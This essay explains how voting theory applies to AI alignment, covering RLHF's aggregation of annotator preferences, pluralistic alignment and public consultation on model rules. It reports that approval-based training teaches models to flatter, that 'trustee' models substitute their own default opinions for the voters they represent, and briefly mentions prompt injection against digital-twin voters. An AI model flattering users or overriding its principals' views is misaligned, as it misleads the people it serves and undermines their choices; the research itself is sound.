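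A threshold that counts only votes in favour removes the opponents' incentive not to vote. If closing needs a majority of the votes cast and at least 40 votes in favour, the 45 supporters succeed whether the opponents vote or not. But every absence then has the effect of a vote for the status quo, including that of a resident who didn't care or a carer who couldn't leave the house. The rule therefore needs the same defence as any other rule that favours the status quo.

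### Two close referendums

Two national referendums show how far the winning side's share of the votes can differ from its share of the electorate. In June 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, out of a registered electorate of 46,500,001. On 28 September 2025, Switzerland voted on a law to create an electronic identity (e-ID) for proving who you are online. The Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025) gives the result as 50.39 per cent in favour, on a turnout of 49.55 per cent.

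| | United Kingdom, 2016 | Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning side's share of the votes | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Turnout | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| Winning side's share of the electorate | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| Losing side's share of the electorate | 34.7% | 24.6% |
| Share of non-voters the losing side needed to win at full turnout | 54.9% | 50.4% |

Neither winning side received votes from most of the electorate, and both proposals would have failed under a rule requiring 40 per cent of the electorate to vote for change. After the British vote, a member of parliament could truthfully say that 63 per cent of the electorate had not voted to leave, but 65 per cent had not voted to remain, so the same objection would have applied to either answer.

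The member could infer that more people had voted to leave than to remain and that the agreed procedure had produced a decision, but not that most of her constituents wanted to leave, even if her area had voted that way. Non-voters would have had to favour remaining by about 55 to 45 to reverse the national result. A lead that large is quite possible, as American non-voters showed in 2020, but nobody should assume it without evidence.

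The Swiss result is even weaker evidence of what the population wanted. If the non-voters had voted, a lead for the law's opponents of less than one percentage point among them would have reversed it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* puts the margin at just over 20,000 votes, and reports that a poll published eleven days earlier found 59 per cent in favour and 38 per cent opposed. One explanation it offers is that a property tax vote on the same day affected the result. A Swiss representative could fairly treat the law as adopted, but would have little basis for telling its opponents that the country had rejected their view.

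The result would also have been different under another counting rule. Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) explains that an ordinary law needs only a majority of voters, but a constitutional amendment also needs a majority of the cantons, the states that make up the country. It counts only 7.5 cantons in favour, so an amendment with the same votes would have failed.

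The Swiss electorate includes citizens who live in other countries. *Switzerland to introduce e-ID* (Rutz, 2025) reports that 63.93 per cent of those who voted from abroad supported the law, and that without them the share in favour would have been 50.14 per cent. The law would still have passed, but so narrowly that who may vote mattered almost as much as how people voted. Someone abroad who deals with Swiss offices online may have more use for an e-ID than a resident who lives near the town hall. A foreign citizen who has lived in Switzerland for twenty years could not vote on the law but may need an e-ID just as much.

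## How AI training settles a disagreement among people

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, ask people called annotators to judge the models' answers, and use those judgments to train the models to prefer some answers to others. Annotators often disagree, so training has to turn their judgments into one way of behaving.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it in roughly these steps:

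1. Developers give a partly trained model a question and have it write two answers. An annotator picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many questions.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a scoring function that gives every answer a number r, its reward. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a larger gap brings the chance closer to certainty. The best-fitting rewards are those that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.
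3. Developers then adjust the language model so that it gives answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of the answers are from the old ones. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so β is the strength of the optimization.

If the last step works perfectly, the final probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr).

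*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier projects in which trained labellers disagreed with one another or with the researchers in 37 and 23 per cent of cases. RLHF treats such disagreement as noise around one correct ranking. That can be reasonable when annotators are trying to spot a factual error, because a 60–40 split can then be good evidence for the majority's answer, by Condorcet's reasoning. But the reward model would be fitted to the same 60–40 split if sixty people firmly wanted one answer and forty firmly wanted the other. RLHF would then be aggregating conflicting preferences, even if its designers did not intend it to.

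### Two answers and one setting

Suppose people ask a model whether the town should close its main street to cars, and it can answer only yes (A) or no (B). Sixty of the hundred annotators prefer A. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the odds of A after training are e^(0.41β) to 1, or 1.5^β to 1. The first column of results shows the effect of different values of β, and the other two show the effect when the starting model already leans one way.

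| Optimization strength | Chance of A, even start | Chance of A, start at 90% | Chance of A, start at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| β = 5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| β = 10 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.87 |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 1, training leads it to give each answer as often as annotators prefer it. This is lottery voting with a new draw for every user. At β = 10, it is close to majority rule. An engineer who raises β from 1 to 10 to get more polished answers also cuts the minority's answer from 40 per cent of replies to 2 per cent, perhaps without considering which voting rule would be fair. Because the annotators said only which answer they preferred, adjusting β cannot make the model reflect the larger losses that the forty would suffer.

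The result also depends on the size of the majority. If annotators split 51 to 49, the model gives A only 60 per cent of the time at β = 10, and 98 per cent of the time when β is about 100. But if developers remove the penalty, the best-scoring model gives A every time, even with this split.

### How minority answers disappear

Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". They show that a perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent it, because the starting model also affects the result. The trained model matches the annotators' split only if β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. (Their β is the weight of the penalty, the inverse of the β used here.) If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model won't either, however many annotators prefer it.

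A starting model rarely gives two answers about equal probability. Xiao and colleagues had two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same questions. In most pairs, the starting model was far more likely to write one answer than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. Length may be part of the reason. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, regardless of which one annotators prefer.

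To fix this, the researchers drop the comparison with the starting model and reward the model for spreading its probability over different answers. In theory, the result matches the reward model's preferences exactly, which means 60–40 in the street example. In practice, the method also encourages gibberish, so they apply it only to answers that the starting model was reasonably likely to write. Mismatch with the reward model, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama answers also became more than twice as long, and the text somewhat less predictable, which the researchers count as a loss of quality. Both models are small and old by current standards. The mismatch score also measures only agreement with the reward model, so it cannot detect cases where the reward model is wrong about people's preferences.

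Other researchers have found similar losses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that models trained with the usual penalty can express only a limited range of political views. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the form of the penalty. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's bias would still carry over if the penalty were replaced with another from the same general family.

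### Three or more answers

Suppose there is also a third answer, closing the street only at weekends. Sixty annotators rank full closure first, weekend closure second and an open street third. The other forty rank weekend closure first, an open street second and full closure third. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of annotators who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | Over closed | Over weekends | Over open | Borda score | Majority contests won |
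|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Weekends | 40 | – | 100 | 70 | 1 |
| Open | 40 | 0 | – | 20 | 0 |

An answer's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores, provided that comparisons are plentiful and the reward model can give each answer any score. The argument is short:

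1. At the best fit, the reward model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit.
2. The actual average win rate is the Borda score.
3. The predicted average rises with the answer's reward, and does so in the same way for every answer.
4. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

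In the example, the weekend closure gets the highest reward, although sixty of the hundred annotators prefer full closure to it. Borda scores favour broadly acceptable options, and nobody ranks the weekend closure last. Such an option may be what a divided town needs, but critics of the Borda rule complain that it also favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

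Many developers first simplify the data by recording only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Full closure now ranks first, so a step that looks like data cleaning has changed the winner. The effect is harsher when there are only two answers, because a 60–40 split is recorded as 100–0. A larger reward gap then always fits the data better, and the 40 percent have lost all influence before anyone chooses β.

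The Borda ranking can also depend on how many wordings of the same answer the data contain. Suppose there are four wordings of the weekend closure, and annotators are evenly split between any two of them. Each wording's average falls to 58, while full closure stays at 60 and moves into first place, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to give less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone must still decide which answers count as close.

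Real reward models also deviate from Borda because they score answers by features that many answers share, so changing one answer's score changes others. Such a model can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A to B.

### What comparisons reveal about stakes

Like votes, comparisons don't show how much each person has at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate the resulting distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Distortion is the worst-case welfare ratio, which was at most 3 for majority rule between two options with scaled utilities.

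Gölz and colleagues assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people choose with some randomness. The more an answer matters to someone, the more reliably she picks it, so her choices reveal something about her stakes. A number η sets how closely choices follow preferences. Suppose each opponent values an open street at 1, each supporter values a closed one at 1/3, and both value the other option at 0. At η = 3, a supporter chooses "close" 73 per cent of the time and an opponent only 5 per cent. Only 46 per cent of all choices are then for closing, so the reward model ranks the open street first, which also has the higher total welfare. At η = 15, almost everyone chooses the option they prefer, the split returns to about 60–40, and the reward model ranks the closed street first, although it produces half as much welfare.

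When each person makes only one comparison, no training method can avoid all such losses. The proof uses an example in which a small minority gets 1 unit of welfare from a particular answer and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets a little from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, annotators split 50–50 on every pair, so the data can't identify the minority's answer, even though that answer yields about η/2 times the average welfare of any other when η is large.

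RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most on the order of η². With a limit on how far the model may move, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. This happens in an example with three answers, where most people love the first and mildly like the second, and a tiny minority likes only the third. Nearly all the comparisons annotators see include the first answer. Because of the minority, the third answer beats the first slightly more often than the second does, so it gets a higher reward than the second. If the starting model almost never gives the first answer, the limit keeps that answer rare, and training shifts the model to the third. RLHF therefore does not always favour the majority, but these worst cases do not measure how much welfare it usually loses.

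Collecting more information from each annotator helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the kinds of preferences that exist and how common each is. How long an annotator takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

### Training without a reward model

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers treat training as a game between two versions of the model instead of scoring each answer. A version wins when people prefer its answer, and developers look for one that no other version can beat on average. That version may need to choose among different answers at random, using a probability distribution that voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

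The method is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. For the residents whose rankings illustrated that paradox, the unbeatable mixture gives "open" 40 per cent of the time, "closed" 40 per cent and "weekends" 20 per cent. RLHF has to rank the three answers in a single order, which overrules one of the majorities.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, about η/2 for large η. The guarantee still holds when developers limit how far training may move the model, as long as the result is compared with the best model within that limit. When there are only two answers and developers set no limit, nothing beats the answer most annotators picked. If they split 60–40 for A, Nash learning gives A every time, so it does not help an outvoted minority on a yes-or-no question.

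### Choosing a model by its effects on welfare

Another proposal begins with how a model's decisions affect people. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set it out mathematically. On the main street, it would work like this:

1. Researchers describe each option by its features, such as quiet, access and trade. From each person's own comparisons, they estimate how much weight she gives to each feature.
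2. They calculate a model's impact, which is how much more or less of each feature its choices would produce than random choices, averaged over the questions it will face.
3. To find the effect on a person's welfare, they multiply each part of the impact by her weight for that feature and add up the results.
4. They search the achievable impacts for the one with the highest total welfare that keeps every person, or every group, above a chosen floor. They then work back to a model that has that impact.

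The search is easy because both welfare and the floors are simple sums of the features. Adding a floor is equivalent to giving more weight to people who would otherwise fall below it.

The same mathematics implies that if the training questions resemble those the model will face, ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, has the same expected effect on welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that answers with exactly the probabilities its reward implies, which for two answers means β = 1 with an even start. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the near-certain majority rule at β = 10.

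They tested the idea on several sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 annotators who had compared answers from language models. Ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than random choices would have, as did a model that maximized total welfare without floors. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

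Floors can help little with a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the floor is zero, so nobody may do worse than under a coin toss. If the model closes the street with a probability above one half, the forty fall below the floor, and if the probability is lower, the sixty do, so only the coin toss is permitted. A lower floor permits more choices. If each supporter may lose up to 0.2 units compared with the coin toss, the best permitted choice is to close the street with a probability of 30 per cent.

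Floors are more useful over many decisions. In the town with ten decisions, tossing a coin for each one would give each of the sixty in the majority 5 units on average and each of the forty in the minority 9. If the forty win the four decisions that matter most to them and the sixty win the rest, each of the forty gets 12 and each of the sixty gets 6, both above the floor. If the sixty win every decision, the forty get nothing. The method depends on having the right features and knowing roughly which questions the model will face. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say who should set the floors, but they note that those who do would gain a good deal of power.

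### When people can have different answers

Developers can often avoid choosing one answer for everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect a divided population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. To see what each can do when one decision binds everybody, suppose the town lets an AI system control the bollards that close the main street.

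The first form, Overton pluralism, presents all the reasonable views. A chatbot could explain the cases for wider closures, for closures with exemptions and for leaving things alone. It is hard to decide which views are reasonable, and a model that includes too many may make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one. Such a system could advise the council and make sure it hears from the pharmacist. But the bollards must be either up or down, and the system can't choose between them just by listing good arguments for both.

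Under steerable pluralism, a model adapts to a perspective that the user or developer specifies. A resident who cannot walk far could ask for advice that puts access first, and her neighbour could ask for advice that puts quiet streets first. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example of how much this can help. Half of the users get 1 unit from one answer and nothing from the other, and for the other half the values are reversed. Any model that treats all users alike gives them an average of 1/2, even if it mixes the answers at random. A model that can tell the two kinds of user apart can give everyone 1.

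Brodkey and colleagues also developed a training method that protects many overlapping groups at once. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees, the best possible single policy for the worst-served group was 1.08 times as good for that group as the trained model. Under Nash learning, the ratio was 1.28. With personalization, people may hear only what they already believe. Personalization also cannot give the pharmacist an open street and her neighbour a closed one. Someone would have to settle the dispute by choosing whose perspective determines whether the street is open.

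Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe one way to do this, which is to train a collection of reward models instead of one. For each pair of answers, A and B, the share of reward models that prefer A should match the share of annotators who do. A system can then pick a reward model at random for each reply. However, matching the overall shares does not show that the system represents everyone. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split.

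For the bollards, matching the distribution means closing the street with 60 per cent probability, as in lottery voting. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control, and that a popular answer can still be harmful. If the system makes a new draw each morning, the street will be closed on about 60 per cent of days, and each side will get its way on some days. But if the council is deciding whether to dig up the road and build a square, a single draw gives one side everything.

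## Whose values an AI system should serve

Before a town lets an AI system control the bollards on its main street, it has to settle three questions. The first is whose views count. This could be the council that bought the system, the company that built it, the residents, or everyone the decision affects, including shoppers from the next village. The second is how the system combines those views, for example by majority rule or by adding up gains and losses. The third is who has the authority to settle the first two.

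A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A company could survey every resident but combine their responses by a rule that only its engineers know. A council could choose the rule in an open meeting but apply it only to residents who have installed an app. The developer of a chatbot that serves millions of people has usually settled all three questions before anyone uses it.

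### Fair principles instead of true ones

One approach would be to find the correct moral theory and build it into the system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives two reasons against this. First, every leading theory in Western philosophy either has implications that most people reject in some cases or leaves too many cases undecided. Second, even someone who found the true theory could not prove it to everyone else. Gabriel follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, whatever evidence and arguments they hear. A powerful system that followed one doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel warns that this could become a form of domination.

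Engineers who have a system learn values from people's behaviour must still decide whose behaviour it should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. People's choices may also be mistaken, so a record of them does not show what anyone ought to do.

Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. One possible source is what they already agree on. Many cultures support human rights, though for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, only tell a system what not to do. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Neither kind settles whether cars may use the main street. Gabriel also cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but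 wide disagreement about what they meant. The sixty and the forty could likewise both support fairness and still disagree about the cars.

Another method is to consider what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to be able to control it, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. If the main street closes, a resident behind the veil has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 40 per cent chance of losing 3. Her expected result is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so she would keep the street open if she cared only about the average outcome.

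People could also vote on the principles. Gabriel sees an advantage in voting because, unlike the other methods, it shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, which can make the principle binding on them. But the town would have to decide who may vote and by what procedure, and a vote on those questions would raise them again. Gabriel accepts that no method will be perfect.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. They think this approach meets the standard of public justification and gives fuller guidance in different contexts (*A Matter of Principle?*, University of Oxford, 2025). Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither crowdsourcing, RLHF nor a written constitution makes a model's answers legitimate where people reasonably disagree (*Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, MINT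 Lab, 2025). If they are right, collecting opinions is not enough to make a process fair.

### A floor that no majority may override

A fair process can still have a terrible result. Gabriel thinks developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices, even those that most of a society supports. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for every AI system. Systems could adapt to different people's values only in ways that meet those standards.

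Kazeev and Phan argue mainly that people reward answers they say they do not want. Most users ask for accuracy, but when comparing two answers they tend to prefer the one that agrees with them. Training a model on their approval therefore teaches it to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would test accuracy by checking forecasts against events, and competence by checking whether advice works.

They treat competence as the goal and the other three as constraints, so a system may not sacrifice honesty for better results. For example, it must tell a patient the truth about a medicine even if exaggerating the benefits might persuade her to take it and so improve her health. If no answer satisfies every constraint, the system should refuse. Under the floor, the system could not tell the pharmacist on the main street that her business will grow if it forecasts that she will lose customers. Once everyone has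 an honest forecast, the floor allows either closing the street or keeping it open.

Requiring an AI system to act lawfully is weak protection against MacIver's bill to kill 49 per cent of the population, because the killing would be lawful once the bill had passed. Kazeev and Phan do not require a system to carry out every lawful request, but a refusal would have to rest on some further limit, such as a right to life. Someone also has to choose the minimum standards a system must meet. Critics object that these standards reflect one culture's values, and Kazeev and Phan reply that each can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. Their reply is convincing for factual accuracy, since a trade forecast turns out right or wrong. It is less convincing for how strictly to enforce honesty, which they admit depends partly on what customers will tolerate.

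Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, opposes making models represent the majority's opinions. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on every proposed building. The Muslims would probably never get permission for a mosque. He thinks democracy should stop people with different beliefs from forcing one way of life on each other, and that voting on a model's values would do the opposite. He adds that many who call for such a vote would dislike the result, since the public is more conservative than they suppose.

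The mosque example is a good reason not to leave some questions to the majority, but it does not show who should decide them instead. Masley is glad that current models reflect many values that he and other educated city dwellers hold but most people do not. Someone outside that group could complain that a minority is now imposing its values on everyone else.

### Feedback as a kind of turnout

Developers who ask the public what it wants hear only from those who answer, just as the council heard from 36 of its hundred residents. In PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, each person wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values people mentioned.

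Truthfulness was the most popular value, with 49 per cent asking for it. Friendly helpfulness came next with 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness with 22 per cent each. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted the model to present all sides, others wanted it to rely on experts or peer-reviewed research, and a few wanted facts they thought experts were too polite to mention. A model that quoted only the council's traffic study would satisfy only some of them.

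On two subjects, people wanted opposite things:

| | Wanted it | Mixed view | Rejected it | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 | 1,271 |
| Guardrails on what the model may say | 106 | 18 | 38 | 1,338 |

About 14 per cent of respondents gave a view on human-like behaviour, and a majority vote among them would have favoured it by 131 to 76. But the survey did not ask about it directly, so the other respondents may have had strong opinions that did not come to mind. Many answers were also conditional, such as a request that the model never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and an annotator who can only pick the better of two replies cannot express such a condition.

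The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and their answers averaged 40 words. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. The percentages therefore show only roughly what these respondents thought of first, and they are a poor guide to the opinions of people who speak no English or have never used a chatbot.

AI developers have met the same difficulty in their own consultations. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes projects that tested ways of asking the public how models should behave. Some teams found that people they had recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behave in general. Most teams struggled to recruit people with little access to digital technology. Low turnout distorts a result most when willingness to take part is connected with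 opinion, as it was here.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for using public opinion to train a language model. People write short statements on a website called Polis and vote on one another's. Researchers turn the statements into a list of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for attempts to involve the public in writing such a constitution and found only one, which was limited to US citizens.

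In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, review how models behave on questions where values matter. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, then adopted some of their suggested changes and rejected others as impractical for now. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80 per cent overall agreement. That average could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rules, or that a persistent minority, a fifth of the people, disagreed with all of them.

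OpenAI later explained that the participants also rated what an answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10, with larger numbers for things they cared about more. These ratings measured how strongly participants felt, but not how much the outcome would affect them, and nothing stopped participants from exaggerating.

### When a sample can stand for a population

A developer cannot ask everyone about everything, so it needs to know how many answers are enough. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies this for yes-or-no issues. Researchers draw a person and an issue at random, record the person's view, and repeat this many times. They then choose the policy that matches the most recorded views from all the policies a model could follow.

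The danger is that the policy fits the sample much better than it fits the population. Let ε be the largest acceptable gap between the two, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Qiu proves that the gap stays within ε for every available policy if the number of recorded views is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ),

where c is a constant and V measures how flexible the model is. V is the largest number of issues on which the available policies include every possible combination of yes and no. If a model can only favour drivers on every issue or favour pedestrians on every issue, V is 1. If it can answer each of 100 issues independently, V is 100, and it needs far more data, because a flexible model can match the accidental features of a sample. Halving the acceptable gap takes slightly more than four times as many answers.

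With enough answers, the policy that best matches the sample also matches almost as many views in the population as any policy could. But a match counts the same whether the person has 1 unit at stake or 3. The researchers must also sample people at random from the whole population and sample issues in proportion to their importance, which somebody has to judge. A larger sample cannot make up for drawing from the wrong group. In the low-turnout referendum on the main street, two-thirds of voters wanted the street open, although 60 per cent of residents wanted it closed. If the council surveyed only voters, a larger survey would give a result closer to two-thirds in favour of opening, which would misrepresent the town.

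### What OpenAI's published rules prescribe

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's rules for its models on 29 October 2026. The rules are organised around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that only the Spec can contain rules of the highest rank, while users can override the lowest-ranking ones.

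People who are neither developers nor users cannot give OpenAI's models instructions, but OpenAI asks the models to consider them, because care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. If the council used such a model to run the bollards, the pharmacist's interests would give the model a reason to be careful, but she would have no vote.

On contested questions, the most relevant values are human agency and honesty. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and to be truthful about what they are unsure of. If a resident asks how to vote on the main street, this favours explaining both cases and letting her choose. Many people seem to want that. In the PRISM survey, 265 people objected to a model that takes sides or tries to influence them, while 12 asked for one. But respecting people's choices does not settle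 what a system should do with the bollards when sixty people choose one thing and forty choose the other.

Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully follow the new version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public consultation as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, though OpenAI currently decides which of the public's advice to take.

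### Who picks the rule

Users can also leave the choice of rule to a model without noticing. Suppose two friends rate restaurants from 0 to 10. One gives the Italian restaurant 10 and the other gives it 3, while both give the Thai restaurant 6. The Italian restaurant has the higher total, 13 to 12, but the Thai restaurant is better for the less satisfied friend, 6 to 3. A model that simply recommends one of them is also applying a rule for weighing the friends against each other.

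Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested how often models do this. He gave three models 1,200 sets of ratings in which the option with the highest total was not the one that was best for the less satisfied person. Half the sets were artificial and half came from real film ratings. The users either did not mention who should choose the rule, kept that choice for themselves, or left it to the model.

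| Model | Nobody mentioned the rule | Users kept the choice | Users left it to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model settled on one option. When users kept the choice for themselves, the models almost always explained which option each rule would lead to and asked the users how to combine their preferences. Their instructions were to consult the users, so this mainly shows that they can follow such an instruction. The first column is more worrying, because people who do not know that there are several reasonable rules will not think to keep the choice for themselves.

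All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, but when free to choose, they differed in how often they picked each rule's winner. Two councils that asked different models for "a fair decision" could therefore get different answers for the same residents. Each case in the experiment involved only two people, so there was no majority or minority, and the results do not show which side models would take on the main street.

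### AI systems as delegates and trustees

An AI system could instead represent each resident separately by voting on her behalf. Its designers must then decide whether it should act as a delegate or a trustee. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles using 100 simulated American voters, whose life stories a language model had written.

As a delegate, a model read a voter's story and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no. In one version, it scored each result from 0 to 100 for six periods of five years, and the researchers added the scores for each answer with the formula

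U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The trustee chose the answer with the higher total.

Changing α can reverse a vote even when nothing about the person represented has changed. Suppose closing the street would leave a shopkeeper 10 points worse off for the first five years and 3 points better off in each of the five later periods. If α is 1, the total is −10 + 15 = 5, so the trustee votes to close. If α is 0.5, the later gains are worth only about 2.9, so it votes to keep the street open.

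The researchers also asked each model for its own answer, without describing any voter. On contested policies, such as immigration, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with this default answer much more often than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

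Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Votes changed most among simulated voters who were Republican or had low incomes. A model used to judge what is good for people may therefore be replacing their opinions with its own, especially when the two differ.

On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, trustees moved towards the experts. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. The models' default answers already matched the experts' on all five subjects, so the trustees may have shown good judgment or simply moved towards their defaults again. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need subjects on which a model's default was wrong. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees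 had served their interests.

### Digital twins and absent voters

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied volunteers in Brazil who compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. He used some of their choices to train "digital twins", models that predict what a particular person would choose, and tested them on the rest. The twins predicted these choices more accurately than assuming that everyone always sides with the candidate closest to their politics.

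Twins could get a town's overall decision right and still misrepresent many residents. If twins voted on closing the main street and were right 75 per cent of the time for both sides, about 45 of the sixty supporters' twins and 10 of the forty opponents' twins would vote to close it. The street would close by 55 votes to 45, as most residents want, but 25 people's twins would have voted against their wishes. If the twins were right for 65 per cent of supporters and 85 per cent of opponents, their overall accuracy would be 73 per cent, but the street would stay open by 55 votes to 45. Fulay and colleagues note that the accuracy of such predictions varies between social groups.

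Gudiño-Rosero found that predictions can be used more safely by adding them to a survey. A random sample of people combined with predictions gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. He also studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a model favour or suppress certain opinions. One such attack on a town's digital twins could change many votes at once.

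Twins could raise turnout on the main street from 36 to 100 without anyone leaving home. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would oppose this even if every prediction were right. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and should not be automated. They also argue that people with conflicting interests and unequal power need fair and transparent decision procedures. If twins vote, a pharmacist who loses has to trust a prediction about each of her neighbours, whereas in a public vote she could watch the count.

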